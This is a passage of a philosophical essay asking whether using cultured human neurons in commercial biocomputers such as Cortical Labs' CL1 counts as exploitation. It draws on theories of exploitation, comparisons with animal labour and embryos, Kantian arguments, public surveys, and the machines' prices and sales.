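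Three imaginary cultures help show where the theories of exploitation differ. The distressed culture's operator trains it with noise that it feels as unpleasant. The comfortable culture also has feelings, but its operator uses no unpleasant signals and keeps it in conditions that feel good to it. The unfeeling culture has no experiences, which is probably true of every culture in use today.

### Dividing the gains

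Wertheimer's theory concerns how two parties divide what they gain from dealing with each other. If a seller would accept $50 for an old television and a buyer would pay up to $100, the sale creates a surplus of $50, and the price determines how much each of them gets. The lost hiker is a counterexample to the idea that a fair price splits the surplus equally. If she values her life at a million dollars, she gets 99.9% of the surplus even at $1,000 a bottle, yet nobody thinks she is exploiting the seller.

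Wertheimer therefore uses an imaginary competitive market as the standard, one in which neither side knows more than the other or can take advantage of the other's desperation. As Kuyumcuoğlu explains the theory in *Reassessing the Exploitation Charge*, a deal is unfair if the parties' shares differ from those they would have had in that market.

A culture cannot take part in any market, because it can't refuse a low price or offer its neural firing to another buyer. A trustee could bargain on its behalf, as a guardian might for a child, and ask for less noise or more hours of rest. But the trustee would get a poor deal, because operators can always grow more neurons. They would never have to compete for a culture, so its share would fall to the cost of keeping it alive, which they already pay because a dead culture is no use to them. Bare survival would therefore pass the test, which suggests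 that the test is wrong for a worker whom the buyer can manufacture. Wertheimer does allow that a non-exploitative price may still be unjust, all things considered.

Older economic theories do no better. Marx thought that capitalists pay workers just enough to keep them alive and working, and the CL1 gives its cells roughly that much. He defined the rate of exploitation as S/V, where V is the value of the workers' labour power and S is the surplus value they produce beyond it. But he counted machines and raw materials separately, as "constant capital", and a culture that a company buys would presumably belong with them. In that case, how the company treated the culture would not affect the rate.

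The economist Joan Robinson's 1933 definition, by contrast, is too broad. It says an employer exploits a factor of production by paying less for it than its marginal net productivity, which is what one more unit of it adds to output. Factors of production include land and capital, so a farmer could exploit a field. The definition would also cover the unfeeling culture, but only in a technical sense that gives no reason to feel sorry for it.

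### Respect and basic needs

Ruth Sample's 2003 theory of exploitation starts from the value of the other person in a transaction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she describes three ways of failing to respect that value: neglecting what the person needs for their wellbeing, taking advantage of an injustice they have suffered, and trading in some aspect of them that nobody should treat as a commodity. She later accepts that commodification alone is not exploitation.

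Someone can be exploited without bargaining, consenting or understanding what is going on. An employer, for example, can neglect the needs of a worker who is too confused to read her contract. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Status of Animals* makes the related point that moral claims bind those who can recognise them, even if the being that has the claim can't state it.

Sample's theory still has to be extended slightly to cover a culture, because it rests on the value of human beings, and a layer of human cells is not a human being. But if the culture could suffer, refusing to extend the theory would be odd, since most people already think an owner should meet a dog's basic needs.

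Identifying a culture's needs is harder. An operator has to supply nutrients anyway, and the culture may need them only to keep working, as a car needs oil. *Moral Limits of Brain Organoid Research* (Koplin and Savulescu, 2020) suggests that a conscious organoid might suffer from a lack of sensory input, and that one with advanced abilities might need a more interesting environment or even company. If so, an operator could give a sentient culture all the nutrients it requires and still neglect its other needs.

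Critics object that a duty to meet other people's needs has no clear limit. Someone who buys an apple from a poor stallholder surely doesn't have to pay enough to support her for a year. But the stallholder has other customers, whereas a culture depends on one operator for everything. *Exploitation and Disadvantage* (2015) raises a different problem for Sample's theory. If the stronger party must always refrain from taking advantage, however the weaker party got into trouble, then people can take reckless risks and leave others to bear the consequences. A culture can't take risks in the expectation that others will show restraint, so this objection doesn't apply to cultures.

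### Vulnerability and domination

In *Protecting the Vulnerable*, Goodin argues that we have duties to anyone vulnerable to our choices, even if we have promised them nothing. He regards exploitation as pressing our advantage over someone we ought to protect. A culture doesn't need to agree to or know anything for this to apply.

In *Exploitation, Vulnerability, and Social Domination*, Vrousalis (2013) sets out three conditions, which he attributes to Goodin, for B to be vulnerable to A: B lacks something it needs to flourish, B can get it only from A, and A is free to withhold it. Vrousalis imagines people stuck in a deep pit during mudslides. They are vulnerable to the mud, but once somebody higher up has a rope, they are also vulnerable to that person. A sentient culture would depend on its operator in this way for everything, unlike an ox, which can find some grass by itself.

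Dependence alone is not exploitation, however. Wertheimer points out that doctors, plumbers and directors of homeless shelters all earn their living from other people's vulnerability. The operator must also use the culture's dependence to get work out of it, as a harsh employer uses hunger to make a worker accept a bad wage. The DishBrain researchers did not use food this way, but they did use noise. If the noise felt bad, the training would fit all three conditions, because the cells would need predictable input and only the researchers could supply or withhold it.

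Vrousalis goes further than Goodin and regards exploitation as a form of domination. He defines it as a systematic relationship in which A uses B's vulnerability to extract a net benefit. On his view, this needn't be unfair, and A needn't intend it. He describes a man who buys a coat very cheaply because he takes the seller for an eccentric millionaire, when the seller is poor and needs money for food. The buyer exploits him without knowing it. An operator who sincerely believed that the cells felt nothing might also exploit them unknowingly.

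But Vrousalis applies his definition to "optimizing agents". A culture that reduces its free energy optimises something, but only in the sense that many mindless systems do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, his later work adds that A dominates B by getting B to treat A's power as a reason to do what A wants. An enslaved woman obeys because she knows what her owner can do to her, but a culture does not know it has an owner, so it cannot obey for that reason.

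If victims of exploitation must understand that someone has power over them, it would be almost impossible to exploit a neural culture, even one in constant pain. This requirement also seems to exclude cases that most people would count as exploitation. Someone who rents out a baby to beggars, to make passers-by more generous, surely exploits the baby, though the baby doesn't understand that anyone has power over it. Vrousalis could reply that this is a different wrong, such as abuse, but calling it abuse leaves out the fact that someone is making money from the baby.

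The philosopher Richard Arneson also objects that using a vulnerability is exploitation only if it is unfair. A man who sells a sandwich at the usual price profits from his customer's hunger but does nothing wrong. That seems right, but there is no usual price by which to judge how a culture is treated. Neglect of the culture's interests is probably what could make its treatment unfair, so Sample's theory is still needed. Goodin's account of the operator's power and Sample's account of what the operator owes make a better test for cultures together than either does alone.

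### Applying the theories to the three cultures

| Theory | Distressed culture | Comfortable culture | Unfeeling culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wertheimer: unfair shares | Yes, because it loses by an arrangement that it never accepted | Unclear, because the market test gives it so little | No, because it can't gain or lose |
| Sample: failure of respect | Yes, because the training neglects its wellbeing | Probably not, if it has what it needs | No, because it has no wellbeing |
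| Goodin: misuse of dependence | Yes, because the operator trains it by withholding what it needs | Only if the operator puts profit before its protection | No, because nothing is bad for it |
| Vrousalis: domination | Probably not, because it can't respond to the operator's power as a reason | Probably not, for the same reason | No |

A culture that is kept comfortable is the difficult case to judge. Its operator may keep it comfortable only because comfortable cells perform well. As long as they do, protecting the culture requires no sacrifice from the operator, and Goodin's theory gives little reason to criticise the arrangement. The real test is how the operator would act if a customer wanted a faster result that only unpleasant signals could produce, or if cutting the rest periods would save money.

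Throwing the comfortable culture away at the end of a rental may not harm it. Koplin and Savulescu argue that self-conscious beings can lose something even in a painless death, because they have desires and ambitions for the future. A culture that had only momentary feelings would have no such plans. It would still lose any pleasant experiences it might have had, and philosophers disagree about how much that matters.

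Using the unfeeling culture isn't exploitation on any theory, unless having goals is enough to give something interests. Its use might still be wrong on some Kantian arguments, but those arguments don't depend on anyone taking unfair advantage of it.

### Is it any worse than using an ox?

In *Tech firms are making computer chips with human cells*, Savulescu, Gyngell and Sawai ask whether using cultures for "cognitive labour" would be any more problematic than using an ox to pull a cart. The comparison has some force as a defence of biological computers. An ox can certainly suffer and a culture probably can't, so anyone who accepts using the ox should find it easier to accept using the culture.

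Making an ox pull a cart may be wrong too, but saying so is too quick an answer to people who keep working animals and think they treat them well. A better reply is that an ox can protect itself in ways a culture can't. It can lie down, limp or refuse to move, and a decent farmer will notice. At the end of the day it can graze with other animals. A culture in a machine has no behaviour outside its task and nothing else to do, so its operator could overwork it for months without seeing any sign of trouble.

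Neural cultures also differ from working animals in what could replace them. For most of history, a farmer without an ox had to pull the plough himself or go hungry, whereas someone who only wants a calculation done can use silicon. In *The Technology, Opportunities and Challenges of Synthetic Biological Intelligence*, Kagan, Gyngell and colleagues defend what they call the subsidiarity principle, which tells researchers to test on whatever has the lowest moral status. They use it to argue for testing drugs on cultures instead of animals, and it works well for that purpose. But silicon has a lower moral status than any sentient tissue, so the principle counts against computing with a culture that feels, unless the culture can do something important that silicon can't. Saving a great deal of energy might qualify, as Kagan and colleagues hope, but playing Doom would not.

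Writers on animal labour have thought about similar problems for longer. Alasdair Cochrane argues in *Animal Rights Without Liberation* (2012) that most animals have no interest in freedom for its own sake, so using them isn't wrong in itself, though making them suffer is. By that standard, an operator could use the comfortable culture without wronging it. In a later chapter, "Good Work for Animals", Cochrane argues that good work for an animal includes pleasure, a chance to use its skills and agency, and esteem from those around it. The comfortable culture would have pleasure, but it's doubtful that moving a paddle by firing counts as using a skill, and esteem presumably means nothing to it.

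His chapter appears in *Animal Labour* (2020), edited by Charlotte Blattner, Kendra Coulter and Will Kymlicka. The collection is about whether treating animals as workers would improve their position or give people a respectable new reason to use them. Blattner's own chapter calls for a ban on forced labour and a right for animals to choose their work freely. A dog can show that it is keen to go out with the sheep, or it can stay in its basket. To choose in this way, a being must be able to compare the work with something else, and present cultures have nothing else to compare it with. Blattner's standard would therefore rule out even the comfortable culture's work, while Cochrane's might allow it. They disagree about whether a being that can't choose loses anything by not having a choice, and Cochrane's position seems stronger for something as simple as a culture.

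### The comparison with slavery

The Ecologist's *Abolish exploitation* likens domesticated animals to chattel slaves, since their owners can treat them more or less as they see fit. It defines exploitation as treating a living being as property. That definition is too broad, because it would mean that a baker exploits his yeast. But the comparison with slavery is worth considering for a culture that feels. A company would own the culture, rent out its activity and dispose of it when it stopped working. The culture couldn't leave and would have no share in what it earned. Wertheimer lists slavery as harmful exploitation without consent, and the distressed culture meets that description.

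The comparison also trivializes slavery by leaving out most of what made it horrific. Enslaved people knew what their owners were doing to them. Owners split up their families and thwarted their plans, and many enslaved people fought back or escaped. Slavery made tools of people who could have run their own lives. According to Koplin and Savulescu, a conscious organoid would be unlikely to be a person, since personhood usually requires capacities such as autonomy, rationality or sophisticated self-awareness.

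The slave owners may teach us more than the slaves' condition does. The philosopher Benjamin Ferguson holds that A exploits B only if A gains unfairly and believes, or ought to have believed, that the gain wrongs B. Some slave owners sincerely thought that nature had made them superior, but they still meet this requirement because they negligently ignored plenty of evidence to the contrary. An operator today who believes that its cultures feel nothing is in a much better position, because the evidence supports that belief. This would change if someone found signs of feeling and the operator, with a business to protect, chose not to look into them.

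### "As nature intended"

Kagan offers a different defence in the article by Savulescu and colleagues. He says that neurons evolved to process information, so a neuron without stimulation is not in its natural state, and that his company's work only lets the cells behave "as nature intended".

Evolution doesn't intend anything, and the fact that a capacity evolved doesn't give others permission to use it. Horses evolved to run, but that doesn't make it acceptable to race a horse to death. Nervous systems also evolved to feel pain. The biological function of neurons is to help an animal survive and reproduce, which playing Pong in a dish does not do.

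A better version of this argument is that stimulation might be good for the cells. Laboratories all over the world keep neurons with no input, and if such cultures could feel, they might find it miserable. Gentle, varied input could then be a kindness. But this would justify only stimulation that suited the culture, and a paying customer might want to send something quite different. The argument is also hard to reconcile with Kagan's other claim in the same statement, that there is no evidence that neurons in a dish have any experience. If they have none, leaving them without stimulation isn't bad for them either. Kagan needs only the claim about experience, which is much the stronger of the two.

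### "It would not otherwise exist"

An operator could also argue that the culture has no complaint, because nobody would have grown it without the business. This is the non-identity problem, which Derek Parfit made famous in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He describes a fourteen-year-old girl who decides to have a child now and so gives him a bad start in life. If she had waited, she would have given her child a better start, but it would have been a different child. Her decision didn't make things worse for the child she has, provided that his life is worth living.

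The operator's argument has the same structure. An act harms a being only if it leaves that being worse off than it would otherwise have been. The culture would not have existed without the plan to use it for computing, and existing is no worse for it than never existing, so the plan does not harm it.

The last step is sound for the comfortable culture but may well be false for the distressed one. If the distressed culture's only experiences were unpleasant, existence would be bad for it. Savulescu and colleagues suggest that the predictable signals after a hit might feel pleasant. If so, the culture would have some good moments too, and one that played well would have a better life than one that played badly, but nobody knows how to weigh the good moments against the bad.

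Gregory Kavka (1982) invented a case in "The Paradox of Future Individuals" that suggests the reasoning is flawed. A slaveholder offers a couple $50,000 to have a child who will be his slave. They hadn't planned to have children, but they agree because they want the money for a yacht. The child's life is hard but worth living, and without the deal he would never have been born. Almost everyone still thinks that the couple and the slaveholder act wrongly.

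One way to explain this is to separate making a being from what happens to it afterwards. The slaveholder can free the child at any time, and the same child will benefit. An operator can likewise turn off the noise once the culture exists. Some DishBrain cultures got silence instead, so gentler treatment was physically possible, although those cultures learned less well. The non-identity problem is irrelevant to a choice between two ways of treating a culture that already exists.

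A company might answer that the choice is not so free, because if it can't earn money with noise, it will close and the cultures will never exist. This resembles the non-worseness claim, which holds that if one has a right not to deal with someone, a consensual deal that benefits both sides and hurts nobody else can't be worse than no deal. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Rethinking the Ethics of Clinical Research* reports that Wertheimer doubts whether any sound argument shows such a deal to be morally worse than refusing to deal. Most writers on exploitation are sceptical of the claim, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia. Even if it is true, it doesn't help the company, because it covers only dealings to which both sides consent.

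This defence can answer a charge of harm without answering a charge of exploitation, as the lost hiker's case shows. The seller leaves her better off than if he had never come by, but we still ask whether he treated her fairly. The operator of a sentient culture could truthfully say that the culture was better off than if it had never existed, and still be giving it much less than they should. Parents can't excuse neglect by pointing out that they gave their child life. This objection to the defence is only as good as our idea of what the operator should provide, and it is hard to name anything the comfortable culture lacks.

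### Could engineers make it enjoy its work?

The most interesting defence relies on designing the tissue so that it doesn't suffer. Koplin and Savulescu suggest that an organoid's genes might be edited so that it can't feel pain or other unpleasant states. An engineer might go further and make the work feel good, perhaps by rewarding the right pattern of firing with something like FinalSpark's dopamine. The culture would then prefer its work to anything else. Steve Petersen's "Designing People to Serve" (2012) defends a similar view, that creating beings who sincerely want to do other people's chores need not wrong them.

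Many people are repelled by the idea of making a being that wants to be used. In *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe*, Douglas Adams imagined a talking animal bred to want to be eaten. It cheerfully recommends its own shoulder, and the hero loses his appetite. The usual explanation is that a being's contentment is poor evidence of fair treatment when the person who profits from using it also caused the contentment. If a master drugged his slave until she loved her work, we would still think he was exploiting her.

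But the drugged slave, unlike the culture, had other wishes, which her master suppressed, and she could have had a life of her own. A border collie is a closer comparison. Breeders shaped its desires over many generations to suit their own purposes, yet hardly anyone thinks we wrong a collie by having it herd if it loves herding. If a culture enjoyed its task and was missing nothing else it could enjoy, Sample's and Goodin's theories would give us no reason to call its use exploitation. The intuition against such use may come from imagining the culture as much more like a person than it is.

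In practice, nobody can check whether the defence is true. An engineer who rewards a firing pattern can see that the pattern becomes more common, but not whether it feels good. Using dopamine as the reward makes this worse, because dopamine seems to have more to do with wanting something than with liking it. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge, who draws this distinction, found that rats that had lost almost all their dopamine stopped seeking food but still showed the usual signs of pleasure when sugar reached their tongues. An engineer who relied on dopamine might therefore produce a culture that craved its work without ever enjoying it, and be unable to tell from the readings.

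Koplin and Savulescu also mention a simpler use of gene editing, which is to reduce an organoid's capacity for consciousness when the research doesn't require it. Nothing suggests that a computer needs to feel anything to compute. An engineer who understood feeling well enough to make the work pleasant for the culture could probably prevent feeling altogether, and would then not have to guess what it enjoyed.

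## Can it be wrong to use neural tissue as a tool if it feels nothing?

If an engineer prevented a neural culture from feeling anything, using it would not wrong the culture itself. Some people would still object to renting out human brain cells by the hour, and they aren't obviously mistaken. Most of us think it is wrong to use a dead man's skull as an ashtray, even though he feels nothing. It is harder to say whether the same reasoning applies to neurons grown in a dish, because they were never part of anyone's brain.

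### Kant's rule about means and ends

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant tells us to treat humanity, in ourselves and in others, never merely as a means but always also as an end. The word "merely" is important because the rule allows us to use people as means if we also treat them as ends. A householder who hires a plumber uses her as a means to working pipes, but she took the job for her own reasons, and he respects those reasons by keeping to the deal. One of Kant's examples of wrongdoing is a man who borrows money on a promise he doesn't intend to keep. The lender can't agree to what the borrower is really doing, because the lender doesn't know about it.

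Kant's rule against treating humanity merely as a means doesn't protect neurons just because they are human and their operator uses them purely as a means. By "humanity" Kant means rational nature, the ability to choose ends and act for reasons. He thought morality would bind rational beings of any kind, including any on other planets. He calls anything without reason a thing, with value only as a means. A culture that gets slightly better at Pong can't consider whether to play, so the rule doesn't protect it.

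Newborn babies and people in comas can't choose ends either. Kantians usually answer that the baby will come to reason and that the patient is a person whose reason is impaired. Whether or not these answers succeed, neither applies to a culture, which was never a person and won't become one. Lavazza and Reichlin (2023), in *Human Brain Organoids*, describe a similar principle for protecting what is human, which forbids experiments that treat an individual as a mere means. They also say that organoids are not organisms and cannot develop into human beings. It is therefore hard to see which individual the operator of an unfeeling culture would be treating as a mere means.

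Even if the tissue feels nothing, using it might wrong the donor. Kant thought that people could wrong themselves by treating their own bodies as goods. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he condemns selling a tooth to be transplanted into someone else's mouth, and he has milder doubts about selling one's hair. A blood sample seems closer to hair, because the body replaces it. This objection concerns the donor's conduct and what others owe the donor. It doesn't make using the tissue wrong if the donor knew about the use and agreed to it.

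### Does it make people callous?

Kant had another argument, which he used to explain why cruelty to animals is wrong. In his lectures on ethics, he says that a man who shoots his dog because it is too old to work breaks no duty to the dog. But the man damages his own capacity for kindness, and other people may suffer as a result. Kant later made a similar point about wantonly destroying beautiful crystals and plants, which feel nothing, so his argument could also apply to unfeeling neural tissue.

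Whether using neural tissue would coarsen the user depends on psychology. A man who beats a dog has to harden himself against its whimpering, which sounds a lot like human distress. Someone who rents a culture over the internet sees spike counts on a screen, which give him nothing to harden himself against. The effect would also depend on what he believed. Using the neurons couldn't coarsen him if he thought he was renting ordinary silicon, but a customer who falsely believed that a silicon chip was full of human neurons would run the full risk. The risk of coarsening is therefore at most an objection to a certain attitude, which a user could have without any tissue or avoid while using it.

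Dissection in medical schools is a useful comparison, because human corpses look far more like people than neural cultures do. The sociologist John Evans (2024), in *Translational Bioethical Decision-Making*, notes that more than 90% of conventional American medical schools hold memorial ceremonies for the bodies their students dissect. He quotes a sociologist who studied these ceremonies and found that students and teachers felt an urgent need to show that dissection was honourable. People who use human bodies as tools therefore seem to feel that something is at risk, but they respond by holding a ceremony, not by giving up dissection. Nobody seems to have tested whether working with neural cultures changes how people treat one another, so the indirect argument is still a guess.

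### The comparison with artificial wombs

Lavazza and Reichlin give three grounds for moral concern about brain organoids. One is that organoids might become sentient, which doesn't apply to tissue that feels nothing. Another is an analogy with artificial wombs, machines that would carry a pregnancy outside a woman's body. A third concerns computers that contain organoids and animals with organoids in their brains.

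They turn to the artificial womb after rejecting a comparison with abortion. An abortion ends the development of an organism that would otherwise become a person, while an organoid is only like an organ, and no one grows it to produce a child. Research on artificial wombs seems to them a closer comparison, at least for now. Like an organoid researcher, a scientist who kept a human fetus in such a device purely for research would be making something of uncertain moral status in a laboratory, without intending to produce a child.

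Critics of artificial wombs worry that the fetus would miss early contact with its mother, that their bond would be weaker, and that people would come to see children as products subject to quality control. Lavazza and Reichlin think the last worry makes sense even if no child is born. Growing human life in a machine could encourage what they call a "manipulatory" attitude, which might spread to embryos and fetuses. By analogy, treating organoids as mere clusters of cells might express disrespect for the human capacity to feel and weaken the values that protect human beings.

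The analogy loses most of its force when the tissue feels nothing. The missing contact would harm a child, and the weaker bond would harm both child and mother, but an organoid has no mother. Lavazza and Reichlin also support the comparison partly by saying that organoids, like fetuses, might have some form of sentience. Without that possibility, the argument rests on their suggestion that the attitude may spread, for which they offer no evidence.

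Critics made a similar prediction in the 1970s, when doctors began to fertilise human eggs in the laboratory. They feared that people would come to regard the children as manufactured goods. The psychologist Susan Golombok and her colleagues later studied these families and found that the parents were, if anything, warmer and more involved than parents who had conceived naturally. Those parents had badly wanted a child, and nobody wants an organoid in that way, but the case still shows that people can make human life by technical means without coming to think less of it.

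### Embryos and corpses as symbols

Some philosophers think an object without interests can still deserve respect because of what it stands for. Bonnie Steinbock argues in *Life Before Birth* (1992) that an early embryo has no interests, and so no moral status, but is a powerful symbol of human life. On her view, scientists may destroy embryos in important research, but nobody should use them for frivolous purposes such as making jewellery. Perhaps a company should likewise not use human neurons for trivial purposes.

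This view has an awkward consequence. Daniel Callahan pointed out in "The Puzzle of Profound Respect" (1995) that it is strange to claim profound respect for an embryo while pouring it down the sink. Evans partly answers this by saying that respect doesn't rule out sacrifice for a higher cause. People honour volunteers in medical trials while still exposing them to risk. But those volunteers agreed to take part. An embryo or a culture can't consent, so respecting it can only mean having a good enough reason for what is done to it and behaving decently about it.

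A neural culture is also a weaker symbol than an embryo, which is a stage everyone has passed through. An organoid, unlike a flat layer of neurons on a chip, at least resembles part of a developing brain, and the Nuffield Council on Bioethics says that people across cultures regard the brain as the centre of identity. But a visitor to a laboratory couldn't tell human neurons from mouse neurons by looking, so the symbolism depends heavily on being told that the neurons are human. Some of its power also comes from names such as "mini-brain", which the Council reports that prominent scientists want to abandon. A company that called its product a brain for publicity would be responsible if customers then felt uneasy about using it.

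Many countries let researchers experiment on embryos and destroy them up to the fourteenth day. Lavazza and Reichlin explain that one reason for this limit is that the embryo has not yet begun to form a nervous system and so cannot feel pain. Because the limit is partly about future feeling, it gives only partial support to a purely symbolic objection. If a society allows the destruction of an unfeeling embryo for good reasons, it is hard to see why it should be stricter with an unfeeling neural culture, which could never become a person.

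The philosopher Joel Feinberg made a more general objection in "The Mistreatment of Dead Bodies" (1985). He was writing about people who opposed taking organs from the dead out of respect for the human body. Feinberg agreed that a corpse is a natural symbol of a person, but thought it sentimental to protect the symbol rather than the people who needed the organs. His argument seems right to me for life-saving uses, but it doesn't justify an ashtray, because an ashtray doesn't save anyone.

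### The feeling that a connection remains

In a national survey of the US public, Evans described a brain organoid and told respondents that scientists hoped to use such tissue to develop treatments for diseases such as Alzheimer's. Of the respondents, 41% agreed that an organoid should be thought of as an extension of the person who donated the skin cells, 28% disagreed and the rest were neutral. *The Public's Ethical Issues with Brain Organoid Research and Application* (Evans, 2022), an earlier paper on the same survey, reports that 38% agreed that an organoid, if it could think, might have the donor's thoughts.

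Evans told different survey respondents that the organoid had no consciousness or the consciousness of an insect, a pig or a human fetus, and this made no difference to how they thought people should treat it. Much of the public seems to care more about whose tissue it is than about whether it can feel, which is what philosophers mostly argue about.

Evans distinguishes two beliefs that are easy to confuse. The first, that an organoid might have the donor's thoughts, is a factual claim, and it is false because a skin cell doesn't carry memories. The belief that something of the donor's essence remains is closer to a moral or religious claim, and no experiment could refute it. He thinks many people will keep believing it however much biology they learn.

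If a donor would feel that part of herself was inside a rented computer, that is a good reason to tell her about the computer before she gives the sample, and a reason to speak of the tissue with some tact. Evans recalls the daughter of Henrietta Lacks, whose cancer cells became a famous laboratory cell line without her consent. The daughter looked at the cells through a microscope and said that they were her mother. A scientist who laughed at her would have wronged her even if the cells were not her mother.

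The belief can't show that we owe anything to the tissue itself, and it doesn't make using the tissue wrong when the donor is happy for it to be used. About 70% of Evans's respondents agreed that the research should continue, and only 9% disagreed. Similarly, people who think a transplanted heart carries something of its donor don't usually conclude that surgeons should stop transplanting them.

Surveys of Americans also can't represent everyone's views, as a BioNews review of Evans's work points out. *Ethics and Regulation of Human Brain Organoid Research*, a set of recommendations from the Asia Pacific Neuroethics Working Group, adds that attitudes vary widely with culture. They also vary with religion within the United States. Cate, Villanueva and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes About Human Brain Organoids*, surveyed 2,030 adults and found that 31% thought it wrong to create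 brain organoids whatever the benefits. The figure was 14% among atheists and agnostics and 38% among non-Catholic Christians.

It is not clear how firmly people hold this view. Only 21% of the same sample opposed research on organoids, so at least one person in ten said creating them was wrong but did not oppose the research. Perhaps they meant that creating them was regrettable, or perhaps they hadn't thought about it much before the survey.

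### Is disgust a good guide?

Evans suggests that people feel disgust when something crosses a line their culture takes for granted, such as the line between human and animal or between organism and machine. A biological computer crosses the second. Leon Kass defended this sort of reaction in "The Wisdom of Repugnance" (1997), an essay against human cloning. He argued that repugnance sometimes expresses wisdom we can't fully put into words, and that we would rightly distrust someone who needed an argument against eating human flesh.

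But people have felt the same disgust at things that weren't wrong. Martha Nussbaum shows in *Hiding from Humanity* (2004) how often societies have directed disgust at minorities, and many white Americans once felt it at marriages between black and white people. Disgust also fades with exposure. In a BioNews review of Evans's *Disembodied Brains*, a doctoral researcher who works with organoids confirms his observation that scientists lose the "yuk" response. Familiarity may have corrected a mistake or dulled a sound instinct. We can't tell which from the feeling itself, so we need some other reason to trust it.

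Lavazza and Reichlin take a moderate position on biological computers. They see no inherent moral objection to using human cells to improve a device, and they think appeals to dignity are easily overcome. An engineer could, for instance, edit the cells' DNA so that it matched no person who had ever lived. But this answers only the worry about a particular donor. Apart from identical twins, every baby has a genome that nobody had before and is no less human for it, so the editing wouldn't persuade someone who thinks that human tissue as such has dignity. The better reply is that nobody has explained why a few neurons should have the dignity of the person they might have belonged to.

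Lavazza and Reichlin think the strongest objection is that people would be uncomfortable using such devices. They compare this discomfort to the taboo on eating human flesh, which would lead most people to refuse human meat even if it were grown in a laboratory without hurting anyone. They see no urgent need to talk people out of a taboo that doesn't lead to discrimination. That is reasonable, but respecting the taboo mainly protects people who don't want a computer with human neurons, and they can use an ordinary one. Their discomfort is a reason to label the machines honestly, but only a weak reason to forbid them to others.

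### Does it matter what the tissue is for?

If using unfeeling tissue wrongs nobody, the use doesn't need a noble purpose to justify it. Purpose matters only if there is some moral objection to the use, such as that it disrespects a symbol many people care about or goes against what a donor expected. Curing a disease can then outweigh much stronger objections than amusing an audience can.

Most people seem to care about purpose. Evans thinks his respondents supported organoid research because he presented it as medical, and that support would otherwise have been much lower, but he didn't test this. In their later survey, Cate and colleagues mentioned faster and more efficient computers as well as medicine, and about 59% of respondents supported the research. We can't attribute the difference from Evans's 70% to the mention of computers, because Cate and colleagues also asked a different question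 and mentioned putting organoids into mice. An experiment that varied only the purpose would be easy to run and much more informative.

The argument about purpose came up when Cortical Labs' neurons played Doom. Barnes (2026), in *The disembodied brain cells playing video games*, reports that Kagan defended the company's work as serving the greater good. Barnes partly sympathizes, but asks what playing Doom has to do with it. One answer is that a game can be a convenient test of whether tissue responds to a changing environment, as Pong was. The violence on the screen is irrelevant to the cells, which receive only pulses. But more than 40 million people watched the clip, presumably few of them for the technical details. As publicity, it drew some of its appeal from the same idea that makes people uneasy, that a bit of a human brain is shooting at things.

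Cheaper computing is a weaker reason to use neural tissue than medicine, but a stronger one than entertainment. Large energy savings would be a serious benefit, but so far they are only hoped for, so they should count for less than benefits already achieved. An operator also can't justify every use by pointing to the best one. According to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, FinalSpark's users don't have to say what they intend to do with the organoids, so the company can't promise that all their work is medical research.

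### Human neurons and mouse neurons

In DishBrain, mouse neurons did the same job as human ones, though slightly less well. If using the human neurons is wrong and using the mouse neurons is not, the reason must be their origin, since we are assuming that neither culture feels anything.

Medical researchers have a good reason to prefer human cells. The National Academies' *The Emerging Field of Human Neural Organoids, Transplants, and Chimeras* (2021) explains that rodent brains and brain cells differ from human ones in structure, chemistry and response to drugs. So a researcher who wants to know how a drug affects people may learn little from a mouse. Someone who only wants cells to move a paddle has no such reason, unless human neurons turn out to compute considerably better.

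Human origin seems to matter in other cases. Arenson, on the Blog of the APA, points out that we protect people in a vegetative state from experiments even if they no longer count as persons. But such a patient is a human being, while a culture is human only in the sense that a hair is. Evans found that most Americans define a human being as someone born of a human or made in the image of God. A culture isn't born of anyone, and Evans expects the public will never regard an organoid as human, however complex it becomes. Arenson herself doubts that moving the debate from sentience to humanity solves anything.

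Laboratories have also used human cells as tools for decades with little controversy. Cosmetics companies test products on lab-grown human skin, and although the purpose is minor, campaigners welcome the practice because it spares rabbits. Lavazza and Reichlin agree that growing skin cells raises no moral concern. A defender of the symbolic objection can say that neurons are different because of what the brain means to us. That would explain why people feel differently about neurons and skin cells, but it would support only a modest preference for using something other than neurons when nothing important is at stake.

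Mouse neurons may be a poor alternative to human ones, since the DishBrain team killed pregnant mice to get them. A laboratory that went back to dissecting mouse embryos out of respect for humanity would be harming mice, which can suffer, to avoid using human cells that feel nothing. Mouse stem cells could avoid the killing, and silicon avoids the problem altogether.

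## How do profit and mass production change the moral picture?

Profit changes the number of cultures and what their owners have reason to want. It can't by itself give a culture feelings, because a neuron fires in the same way whether a university or a company owns it. But a company that starts to worry about its tissue has customers to supply and investors to satisfy, so it can't stop as easily as a research group, which can end the experiment and publish its concerns.

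### What the machines cost and who uses them

Cortical Labs launched the CL1 in March 2025 at about $35,000. Customers who buy a full rack of 30 pay $20,000 a unit, according to Jacobs in *This $35,000 computer made of living human neurons can run Doom*. Al Bayan's *خلايا دماغية للإيجار.. هل تستأجر الشركات عقلك مستقبلاً؟*, which relays a report in Nature, gives a price of about $38,000. The company also rents out machines that it maintains. *Melbourne biotech launches cloud service powered by living neurons* (2026) explains that customers pay by credit card and upload a Python program, much as with any other cloud service.

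Sources disagree about the rent. TechRadar's *What a deal! You can now rent human brain cells* gives $300 a week, or $1,300 a month. ENTER.CO's *Primer computador biológico utilizando neuronas humanas, no es ficción* gives $2,200 a month, citing The Straits Times, a Singapore newspaper. That figure may be in Singapore dollars, which would narrow the gap but not close it. FinalSpark lets anyone experiment on its organoids for $1,000 a month, according to National Geographic's *Scientists want to build 'living' computers*, and Spichak adds that nine universities got free access.

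Nobody outside Cortical Labs seems to know how many machines it has sold. The usual figure of 115 comes from a forecast. Slashdot's *World-First Biocomputing Platform Hits the Market* quotes IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, as writing in 2025 that the first 115 units "will begin shipping this summer". Jacobs later wrote that the company began shipping them that year, but that doesn't show how many arrived. According to Al Bayan, the company counts about 40 customers, including owners and people who pay for remote access, and another 4,000 people are waiting. If all 115 machines had been sold, the average owner would have several. ENTER.CO gives about 20 paying customers, but only for the Melbourne site, so both counts may be right.

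The sites are better documented. Data Center Dynamics' *Australian startup Cortical Labs unveils world's first commercial biological computer* reported that in 2025 Cortical Labs hoped to have four racks of 30 units ready for remote customers by the end of the year. The company told DataCentreNews UK that all 120 units in Melbourne were running by April 2026 (*Cortical Labs CL1 commercial milestone after AUD $245k grant*, 2026).

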